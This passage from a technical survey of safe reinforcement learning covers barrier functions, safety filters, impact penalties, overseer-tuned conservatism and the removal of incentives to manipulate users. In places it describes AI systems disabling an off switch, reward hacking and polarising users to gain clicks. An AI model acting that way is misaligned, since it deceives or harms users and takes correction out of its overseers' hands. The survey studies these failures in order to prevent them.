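The function $h$ measures the margin that is left. It is positive or zero in the safe states and negative elsewhere. In the form that *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) uses, every action must satisfy

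$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\rho)\,h(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\rho$ is the largest share of the margin that the system may use in one step. (Papers usually write this share as $\gamma$, which here stands for the discount factor.)

If the limit is 27 °C and the temperature is 25 °C, the margin is 2 degrees. If the system may use at most a quarter of the remaining margin per step, the temperature may rise by at most 0.5 degrees in the next step, to 25.5 °C. If it rises that far, the following step may add at most 0.375 degrees. After ten steps at the fastest permitted rate, the temperature is 26.89 °C, and it never goes above 27 °C.

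A filter then applies the same kind of projection as before, reducing the policy's request for 5 kW to 1 kW. Projection onto the limit itself would have allowed 4 kW. As *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains, a smaller share keeps the system further from the limit. With a share of 1, the room could go straight to 27 °C.

The guarantee holds because a margin that starts at zero or more can never become negative if the rule holds at every step. But $h$ counts as a barrier function only if every safe state has at least one action that satisfies the rule.

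### When the model, sensors or actuators fall short

Every method that checks actions needs a model of their effects. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that none of its three methods applies without such a model. A wrong model can also invalidate the guarantee. If a fault raises the tank's inflow to 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and cause an overflow, even with the shield working as designed.

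Engineers can allow for errors in the model by subtracting a safety margin from the limit on each prediction. In the room with the barrier rule, a margin of 0.4 degrees lowers the highest permitted prediction from 25.5 to 25.1 °C. The real temperature then follows the original rule as long as the prediction is no more than 0.4 degrees too low. Engineers rarely know the size of the error, however, and a larger margin than necessary reduces performance.

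*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) presents a controller that reduces the allowance using live data. It starts with a value known to be large enough and tests smaller ones. Each smaller value has an evidence score that starts at 1. In an example from the paper, the controller multiplies the score by 1.05 when the error stays within that value and by 0.55 when it does not. If errors exceeded the value at least 10% of the time, the score would not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most 5%. A score of 20 therefore justifies using the smaller value. Sixty-two good predictions in a row are enough to reach it, and each bad one adds about twelve to the number needed.

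The controller can check the evidence score after every step, whereas an ordinary significance test repeated that often would be unreliable, because each repeat adds another chance to pass by luck. However, the score describes past errors, so the method also needs a bound on how much the risk could rise later. The method assumes that the controller can observe the full state and that the initial allowance always works. Trakas and colleagues tested it on simulated navigation.

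The limit must also allow for sensor error. If a thermometer can read up to 0.6 degrees too low, a reading of 26.8 °C could mean that the room is at 27.4 °C. The engineer can lower the limit on the reading to 26.4 °C, but this works only if the error has a known maximum. It doesn't help with a quantity that has no sensor, such as the boundary between hot and cold water in the Darmstadt tank. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) aims to develop filters that both account for limited perception and intervene gradually, a combination it reports is missing from earlier work.

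Actuators can also be too weak. Suppose that afternoon sun warms a room by 0.5 degrees per step and the air conditioner can remove only 0.2. If the room is at 26.8 °C, it will reach at least 27.1 after the next step, even with the air conditioner at full power. If the sun lasts for four steps, the room has to start at 25.8 °C or below to stay within the limit. A valid barrier function has to exclude states from which the equipment cannot keep the system safe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that the set of certified states can therefore be no larger than the largest set in which safety is achievable, and may be smaller.

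A backup controller, one already known to be safe, is a practical way to find such states. The filter predicts what would happen if the backup took over, and permits an action only if the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. The prediction can be wrong if the model contains unknown values, such as a vehicle's mass. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) estimate these values and tighten the limits to allow for the remaining error. They prove that this keeps a system with limited actuators safe, as long as the model's equations have the right form and only the values in them are uncertain.

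A filter can also have side effects. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) points out that research on the robustness of filters has mostly focused on whether the system stays safe, not on how much stability it loses when the filter intervenes. For example, a filter might keep a room below 27 °C by making the heating valve open and close constantly, which would wear it out early. The paper's method for measuring the loss of stability covers only linear systems with a simple kind of limit.

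Engineers can rely less on the checker by giving the learned policy less control. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes systems in which the policy only adjusts the settings of conventional controllers or chooses the targets they follow, as it did in the cars on Interstate 24. Engineers can also test policies before using them in the plant. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated copy of a data centre's cooling system and a review by experts.

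### Fixed limits for recommenders

A platform can easily set limits on what its recommender shows. It can exclude illegal videos, keep adult ones off children's accounts, and cap how often a person sees the same topic. The platform already records the data these rules need, so it can remove forbidden videos from the list before the policy chooses, which is a form of masking.

Limits on what happens to viewers are much harder to apply. A platform that wanted to keep people from becoming polarised would have to measure polarisation, decide how much is too much, and predict which videos would push a given person past that point. Without such predictions, it could not build a shield or a barrier function.

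A platform can cap exposure instead of limiting the effect directly, but the effect may still accumulate. In the earlier worked example, each partisan item had a 10% chance of permanently polarising a neutral user. A cap of three partisan items a week would keep the risk in the first week to 27%, but after ten weeks at the cap, 96% of initially neutral users would be polarised. To choose a cap that limits the total risk, the platform would need to know the chance of polarisation per item, which real platforms are not given.

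Limits on averages have the same weakness with users as with runs. Suppose an assistant may cause an average harm of 0.05 per user. If it does harm of 1 to each of the 2% who are vulnerable and none to anyone else, the average is 0.02, which is within the limit. Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy assistant learned to target a minority that was also 2% of users. A limit for each person would rule this out, but the developer would have to measure the harm to each person.

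Some researchers compare a new system with the current one instead of setting an absolute limit. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, calls a new ranking safe if it performs at least as well as the current one. This is hard to estimate from old clicks, because people click less on items lower down. The usual remedy is to reweight the data, as the off-policy correction on YouTube does. For example, a click at a position that only one viewer in ten looks at counts as ten clicks. With little data, a few such clicks can make a bad ranking look good.

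Gupta's first method therefore optimises a cautious estimate of performance. If a new ranking is estimated to get 5.2 clicks per page but could plausibly get as few as 4.7, it doesn't count as an improvement on a current ranking that gets 5.0. This guarantee depends on a model of how people click. The second method, proximal ranking policy optimisation, works without such a model. It removes the incentive to move the new ranking too far from the current one, which limits how much worse the new ranking can perform even if users behave in the most damaging way possible.

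This protects the platform against a bad update but doesn't necessarily protect users. If the current ranking polarises people, a new ranking that polarises them just as much can count as safe. A more harmful ranking can also count as safe if it earns more clicks, as the partisan policy did in the worked example.

Harm that appears late is a further problem. In the Lagrangian example, the multiplier fell by 0.1 in each cautious round until the risky policy scored higher again. A recommender trained this way could drop a harmful topic after complaints, then return to it once the complaints stop and the penalty has shrunk.

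Hiremath (2026), in *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization*, studies a related problem in a simulation of content spreading through a network. Harm registers 50 steps after the content reaches a sensitive part of the network. The test introduces content, removes it for 200 steps, then resets the visible state and reintroduces the same content with the policy unchanged. When the policy was penalized for delayed harm during training, the second wave was about as large as the first.

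Hiremath's remedy is a lasting record of where harm occurred, which the platform uses to make those parts of the network harder to reach. With this record, the peak of the second wave was 33% of the first, and the system kept 82% of its reward. With a shield that kept the same reward, the second peak was still 78% of the first. When Hiremath turned off the rerouting during the second wave only, the peak returned to 91%.

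These results are weak evidence about real platforms. The simulated policy could choose only between aggressive, moderate and conservative ways of introducing content, so it had little room to avoid the harm on its own. Hiremath also proves that the second wave must match the first on average unless the policy or the network's response changes, but this follows almost directly from the assumptions. A real platform would have to detect the delayed harm and trace it to the content that caused it. Hiremath warns that if the platform blamed the wrong content, a lasting record would keep suppressing that content long after an ordinary penalty would have faded.

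## Second view: penalise unnecessary changes to the environment

Limits protect only what designers think to list, and nobody can list everything a system might disturb. Designers can instead penalise the system for changing more than its task requires. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) hope this would let designers specify what a system should do without also listing everything it shouldn't.

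A penalty is also more flexible than a ban. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase to save time with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Both are irreversible, so a rule against irreversible acts would forbid the omelette, however valuable it was. With a penalty of the right size, a robot walks around the vase because the shortcut saves little time, but it still breaks the eggs.

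Such a penalty can cover harms that nobody listed because damage tends to hinder many goals at once. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot with a faulty reward. If the fault sends the robot to the wrong place, its designers can correct the reward and lose little, but if the robot wrecks an expensive machine, correcting the reward won't recover what the machine could have made. A robot that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also stay able to pursue the right one.

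Recent theory supports the worry about incomplete objectives. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that, under certain conditions, a very capable system that maximises a fixed measure of outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), also by them, points out that the world without the system already contains some of this information, because people have arranged it to suit themselves. A penalty for changing that world uses this information without anyone writing it down.

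### Measuring lost options

Krakovna and colleagues divide an impact penalty into a baseline state $s'_t$, with which the system compares the present state $s_t$, and a measure $d$ of the difference. At each step the system receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task and $\beta$ is the penalty weight.

The simplest measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But a robot that has broken one vase can never get back, so breaking a hundred more costs it nothing extra. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all possible states:

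$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, and $R(x; y)$ measures how easily the system can get from state $x$ to state $y$. In a deterministic environment, $R(x; y)$ is $\gamma^n$ if the quickest route takes $n$ steps, and 0 if there is no route.

Suppose a room has three vases, so there are eight combinations of whole and broken ones. With no discounting, breaking one vase makes four of the eight unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all three makes seven unreachable, for a penalty of 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, but each broken vase adds only half as much as the one before, so a twentieth would add almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback.

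Attainable utility preservation, the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the system learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the best return it could get on goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Its reward is then

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \beta\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

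where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. The denominator sets the scale, so that losing the ability to pursue every auxiliary goal costs exactly $\beta$. In one small grid world, five random goals were enough to stop a robot from pushing a crate into a corner, where it could never get it out.

This formula penalises gains as well as losses. A system about to be shut down could improve its chances of achieving nearly every goal by disabling its off switch, and a measure that counted only losses would not discourage this. But penalising gains can also discourage improvements that people want, as Krakovna and colleagues note.

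### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a robot can reach its goal in three steps if it knocks over a vase on the second, or in five steps if it walks around. It receives a reward of 1 on arrival, and the discount factor is 0.95. A single auxiliary goal has a value of 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. The robot pays for each action when it starts it, so it pays for the vase after one step of discounting. The two routes are worth

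$$V_{\text{short}} = 0.95^3 - 0.95\beta \approx 0.857 - 0.95\beta, \qquad V_{\text{safe}} = 0.95^5 \approx 0.774$$

The safe route is better when $0.95\beta$ exceeds the difference of 0.084, which means a penalty weight above about 0.088.

The required penalty weight depends on the other rewards. If arriving earned 100 instead of 1, the weight would have to exceed 8.8. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) makes the general point that a fixed penalty is enough only if there is a limit on how much the system values its task, whereas a veto works without such a limit.

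The weight can also be too large. Suppose each ordinary step changes the auxiliary value by 0.1 compared with standing still. The safe route then incurs a total penalty of $0.45\beta$, and at weights above about 1.7 the robot does best by never moving. The safe route now beats the short one only at weights above 0.14, so the designer has to find a weight between 0.14 and 1.7 without knowing that the vase exists. *Conservative Agency* suggests starting with a high weight and lowering it until the system does useful work.

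### Three baselines

The choice of baseline determines which changes count as the system's own. Each of the three common choices can reward behaviour that nobody wants.

| Baseline | What the present is compared with | Behaviour it can wrongly reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the system started | Preventing changes that other people or nature would cause |
| Inaction | The world if the system had never acted | Undoing its own useful work |
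| Stepwise inaction | The world if the system had skipped only its latest action | Leaving a harm it has already set in motion |

Krakovna and colleagues tested these in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer while a robot heads for a goal elsewhere. Under the starting-state baseline, the eaten sushi counts as a loss, so the robot took the dish off the belt, whether the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility. The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

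In another grid world, the robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so the inaction baseline counts an intact vase as a change and penalises it. The robot therefore collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. The stepwise inaction baseline penalises each action only once, so the robot gains nothing by reversing it.

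Stepwise inaction can miss delayed harm. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step and will break even if the robot then does nothing. The usual remedy is to compare two simulations in which the system does nothing from now on, one with its latest action and one without it. In *Conservative Agency*, a version that planned ahead in this way with a perfect model passed all five tests, while a version without a model failed the off-switch test.

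Even with the simulations, a robot can have no incentive to prevent damage that its earlier action will cause. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that goes out to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot receives a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not remove the penalty. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the robot gains nothing by preventing it. The inaction baseline does reward closing the door, because it compares the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start.

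A robot should therefore undo some of its effects, such as the open door, but not others, such as the rescued vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to distinguish between these effects. If the robot earns reward for every moment the vase is safe, rather than once for lifting it, the robot loses reward by putting the vase back.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

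The same paper derives its penalty from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the system to do something else afterwards. Nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. The system therefore receives an extra reward for the future tasks it could still do:

$$\beta D\,(p_1 V_1 + p_2 V_2 + \dots)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, and $V_i$ is $\gamma^n$ if the system could complete that task in $n$ steps. The factor $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before then. In the experiments, each future task was to reach a particular state of the grid, and all states were equally likely.

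On its own, this reward leads the robot to take the customer's sushi, since some future tasks need it. To prevent this, an imaginary second robot is added that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. Both robots attempt the future task, and the real one is rewarded only once both have finished, so $V_i$ becomes $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$, where $n'$ is the number of steps the imaginary robot needs. If the customer would have eaten the sushi under the baseline policy, the imaginary robot can never finish a task that needs it, so the real robot gains nothing by taking it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, no policy can earn more of this extra reward than the baseline policy does.

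The comparison between the real and imaginary robots is harder when events are random. Suppose that a person who walks into the room knocks over a vase one time in ten. The robot should not intervene on those occasions and should avoid breaking the vase on the others, so both robots must face the same random events. This is possible in a simulator, which can replay the events, but not in the real world.

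In the grid worlds, an exact calculation avoided both interference and side effects but ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural network that approximated the calculation could handle that puzzle and caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for a robot with no extra reward. In the sushi world, adding the baseline reduced the network's interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

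### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread far. An agent earns reward by creating or removing certain cells. The reward ignores patterns of green cells, which represent things the agent should leave alone. Agents trained only on the reward performed well but caused large side effects. Damage can keep spreading after an episode ends, so the benchmark keeps the grid running and averages its state over the following steps, as *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains.

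Turner and colleagues tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how its actions affected its ability to increase that reward, then trained on the task with a penalty weight that rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

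The researchers compared it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty. They ran most tasks on four sets of eight random levels, with about five training runs per set. The side effect score was the earth mover's distance between the final green cells and those that would have existed if the agent had done nothing.

| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
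|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Create patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create patterns while other cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | Similar | About 75% |

A simpler penalty, for any difference from the starting grid, led to fewer side effects when the agent had to remove red cells or create patterns among more green cells, but the agent earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward. The grid was then changing on its own, and penalising differences from the starting state works poorly in that case.

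The result is encouraging because the auxiliary goal contained no information about green cells. But the main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more levels. Turner and colleagues also can't fully explain why one auxiliary goal worked so well, or why using four or eight made the results worse. They suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve. The agent became more cautious at a weight of 0.5 and stopped moving at higher weights.

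### Adjusting the weight during use

A designer may not be able to find the right weight in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the system runs. Several overseers, which can be small language models, score each possible action $a$ and a cautious baseline action $a_0$. The system takes the action that maximises

$$U(s,a) - \beta_t \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|$$

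where $U$ is the system's own estimate of the action's value and $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$. The weight then changes according to

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 10%, one full violation raises the weight as much as nine clean steps lower it.

This rule has the same form as the Lagrangian update for limits on average cost, but it comes with a bound on the violation rate. Adding up all the changes shows that the total harm above target equals the total change in the weight divided by $\eta$. The weight can't rise indefinitely. Above some level $\bar\beta$, the system always takes the baseline action, which Overman and Bayati assume is harmless. After $n$ steps, the average harm is therefore at most

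$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\beta - \beta_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

If $\bar\beta = 1$, $\beta_0 = 0$, $\eta = 0.1$ and the target is 5%, the rate is guaranteed to be at most 16% after 100 steps and 6.1% after 1,000. This guarantee holds whatever situations the system encounters, even if an adversary chooses them.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with ethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five instances of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it. The table shows the average over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

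| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

Halving the violations barely reduced the agent's reward, if at all, but at the strictest target the agent received only slightly more reward than it would have by always taking the baseline action. The method also kept violations close to their targets in a second test, on coding tasks.

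The update requires someone to detect and score violations, which gives up part of the original advantage of not having to list harms. In the MACHIAVELLI test, the violation counts used to measure harm also determined the baseline action. The test therefore shows that the method can control a known kind of harm, but not that it can find an unlisted one. Late reports also weaken the bound. If harm takes up to 50 steps to appear, as it did in Hiremath's simulation of spreading content, the bound after 1,000 steps rises by 5 percentage points. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

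### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, penalise a system for behaving differently from a policy that people already trust. They assume that the proxy, the reward used in training, has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward in situations the trusted policy encounters. The correlation can disappear in other situations. In Pan and colleagues' highway simulation, average speed was a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars drove roughly as people do, but it stopped being one when a car parked on an on-ramp, which people hardly ever do.

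Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward over the trusted policy is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in proxy reward} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy. The quantity $\chi^2$ compares how often the two policies take each action in each state. It grows quickly when the new policy often does something that the trusted one rarely does.

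Suppose cars wait on the ramp 0.1% of the time under the trusted policy and 10% under the new one. If the policies differ in no other way, $\chi^2$ is about 9.8. With a correlation of 0.6, the proxy gain would have to exceed 2.5 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. If the new policy instead raises a common behaviour from 10% to 20%, $\chi^2$ is 0.11 and a gain of 0.27 standard deviations is enough.

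Developers of chat assistants already use a similar penalty, but it usually compares only the probabilities of actions, and small differences in actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that often gave slightly less insulin than the trusted one took patients far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true reward in three of the paper's simulations. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

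| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on differences in actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Penalty on differences in states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

These results are for the best penalty weight the researchers tried. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object that choosing this weight requires the true reward, which a real designer doesn't have. They also found that the trained policies still reached states the trusted policy never visited, where the theorem gives no guarantee. This happened partly because the network that estimates how unusual a state is had too little training. Liu and colleagues trained that network for longer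 and optimised for the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. This improved worst-case performance, although their worst-case scores exclude runs that reached states the trusted policy never visited.

This kind of penalty discourages unfamiliar behaviour, whether or not that behaviour closes off any options. It therefore penalises the system for taking a harmless new route, but not for repeating a harmful habit of the trusted policy.

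### When the system cannot do nothing

In many real systems, "doing nothing" has no obvious meaning. For a data centre's cooling controller, it could mean turning off the fans, leaving them at their present speed or handing over to a conventional controller. If the default is to turn off the fans, the computers overheat. A measure that counts only losses relative to that default would not penalise a learned controller for ruining a few computers, because the default would have ruined more. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem for a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so the measure does not penalise the driving system for spilling coffee inside the car.

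A plant's existing controller is a more sensible baseline. At Darmstadt, this would be the rules that previously ran the heating network. The learned controller's extra engine starts would then count as a change, as long as some auxiliary goal depended on the engines' remaining life.

A feed also has to show something, and the baseline for comparison could be an empty screen, the newest posts or last month's ranking. In the earlier worked example, each partisan item had a 10% chance of permanently polarising a neutral viewer. Showing her a partisan item therefore raises her risk by 10 percentage points compared with a balanced feed. If the baseline is instead a current ranking that shows partisan items half the time, a partisan item raises her risk by only 5 points and a balanced item lowers it by 5. A measure that penalises any change would penalise both items equally. Penalties aimed directly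 at preference shift also need a baseline.

### Small effects on many people

In the same example, a penalty protects viewers only if its weight $\beta$ is large enough. Suppose each viewer has an auxiliary goal worth 1 until she is polarised and 0 afterwards, and the baseline is a balanced feed. At a discount factor of 0.95, the partisan policy is worth 13.2 and the balanced one 10. Always showing partisan items adds an expected penalty of $0.1\beta/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.95) \approx 0.69\beta$, so the balanced policy is better when $\beta$ exceeds about 4.7. But if the platform averages the penalty over the goals of a million viewers while still counting each click in full, $\beta$ has to be a million times larger. As with a fixed limit, the platform would also need to measure polarisation.

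Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that don't show up in its auxiliary values. A related problem arises when many systems cause harm together. Suppose 100,000 thermostats turn on the heating at the same time and force the grid to start up a gas plant. The plant would still have started if any one of them had stayed off. Comparing each thermostat's action with its own inaction therefore shows no effect on the plant, and none of them is penalised. A company that ran all the thermostats could detect the effect by comparing the whole fleet with a fleet that stayed off. But if the thermostats belonged to many companies, each with too few to make a difference alone, the penalty would still be zero.

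## Third view: remove the incentive to influence people

To limit or penalise polarisation, a platform first has to measure it. Some researchers would instead train the system so that changing its users doesn't increase its reward. A recommender would then receive reward for finding better items, but not for changing users so that they click more.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls parts of the world "delicate" if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. To remove the incentive to influence these parts, a designer has to know which they are but not what they should be like, so nobody has to decide which opinions people should hold.

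This approach also leaves room for people to change. A good documentary may change a viewer's mind without lowering the recommender's reward, whereas a penalty on change would lower it. Removing the incentive may also hold up better as systems become more capable. A stronger optimiser is more likely to find a gap in a list of limits that lets it gain reward by changing users, but this can't happen if changing users doesn't increase the reward.

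### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies auto-induced distributional shift, meaning changes that a learning algorithm causes in its own data. A news recommender might drive moderate readers away, which changes who uses it, or it might change what the remaining readers click on. Such shifts can also be good, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

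An incentive for such a shift is present whenever the shift would improve the algorithm's score. The incentive is hidden if the algorithm would not learn to pursue it, however much capacity and training it had. For example, a recommender that learns only from the next click may never learn that driving away unpredictable readers would improve its score later. A different training method can reveal the incentive.

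Krueger and colleagues built two small tests for this. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first, the second stops varying at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per step, while predicting just over 0.5 for the first gives about 1.25, all of it from the first number. A program fails the test if it learns to make the higher prediction.

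In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table shows its reward.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more reward now and 1 less at the next step. The discount factor is 0, so the agent should defect. An agent that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its future circumstances, as a recommender does when it polarises a viewer.

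Ordinary training methods passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent copying, learners often failed both tests, even though the rewards and discount factor stayed the same.

One reason is that copying can select for rewards over a longer period than the learners optimise for. If several steps pass between rounds of copying, it favours learners whose earlier moves improved their later rewards. But cooperation also appeared when copying happened after every step. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it earns 0 while a habitual defector earns −0.5, and the cooperator gets copied.

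Q-learning sometimes failed without any copying. With a discount factor of 0, it estimates the average immediate reward for each move. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent usually repeats its last move, so defecting mostly earns −0.5 and cooperating mostly earns 0. In 10 of 30 runs, the two estimates stayed close together and the agent kept cooperating. This happened only from a specially chosen starting point, and otherwise the agent always learned to defect.

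Krueger and colleagues used context swapping to hide the incentive again. This method rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so the benefit of a learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner arrives next. Swapping brought cooperation down to nearly the level of ordinary training and stopped Q-learning from failing. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

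Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift in users' interests in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The copies of the service start with the same users but become different over time, so a recommender that suits one copy may not suit the next. Users become more interested in whatever the service shows them, and those who like what they see return more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only when accuracy was above 60%, so a test on a weak recommender would have missed it.

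Engineers who keep whichever version of a recommender gets the most watch time are already doing something like population-based training. Even if they set every model's discount factor to 0, they could still select for models that change their users over many releases.

### Causal influence diagrams

To remove an incentive rather than hide it, a designer has to find the route by which changing users leads to reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, do this with causal influence diagrams. A square represents a decision, a diamond represents reward and a circle represents anything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects. A diagram of a recommender that earns reward for clicks contains two routes:

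$$\text{posts} \to \text{clicks} \qquad\qquad \text{posts} \to \text{opinions} \to \text{clicks}$$

The designers want the recommender to use the direct route, but it can also gain clicks through users' opinions. Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

for some decision $d$. Here $U$ is the total reward, and $U_{X_d}$ is what the reward would be if $X$ took the value that $d$ would give it while the actual decision stayed the same. For the recommender, this means keeping its posts but giving the user the opinions that other posts would have produced. If her expected clicks would then be different, there is an incentive to control her opinions.

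Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the reward. A designer can therefore check whether the incentive is possible without any numbers, but the path doesn't show how strong it is. In the earlier polarisation example, the path through the viewer's opinions exists at any discount factor above 0, but polarising her increases the total discounted reward only when the factor is above about 0.77.

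Their remedy is to prevent changes in the user's opinions from affecting the reward. A separate model predicts how often the user would have clicked if she still had her original opinions, and the recommender is rewarded for those predicted clicks instead of the real ones. It still has an incentive to show her things she likes, but no longer benefits from changing her preferences. The predictions have to exclude the influence of earlier posts, for example by estimating how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

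Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. If someone becomes interested in politics on her own, the recommender will keep showing her little political content, because the model still describes her old interests. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a similar point about personalised assistants, which target a user's current preferences and do not account for changes in the user or society. Updating the model would solve this but could bring back the incentive, because a taste that the recommender created looks the same in the click data as one that developed independently.

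Other remedies come from research on systems that tamper with their own reward functions. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that most of these remedies assume that the hidden quantity does not affect what the system observes next. A recommender breaks this assumption because it has to learn what users like from their clicks, which depend on their hidden opinions.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues turn the idea of cutting a path into a general training method:

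1. Divide the state into a delicate part $Z$, such as opinions, and the rest, $S$.
2. Choose a default action $\bar a$ and forecast how $Z$ would develop after it.
3. For each possible action $a$, calculate the return as if $Z$ followed that forecast, while $S$ responds to the action.
4. Take the action with the highest return, then repeat from the state that actually results.

The system therefore maximises

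$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r\big(S_t(a),\, Z_t(\bar a)\big)\right]$$

The best forecast comes from simulating what would happen under a trusted policy. If that isn't possible, designers can use a rule for how $Z$ usually changes, or assume that it stays the same. The forecast must not depend on the action being considered, because that dependence would restore the incentive.

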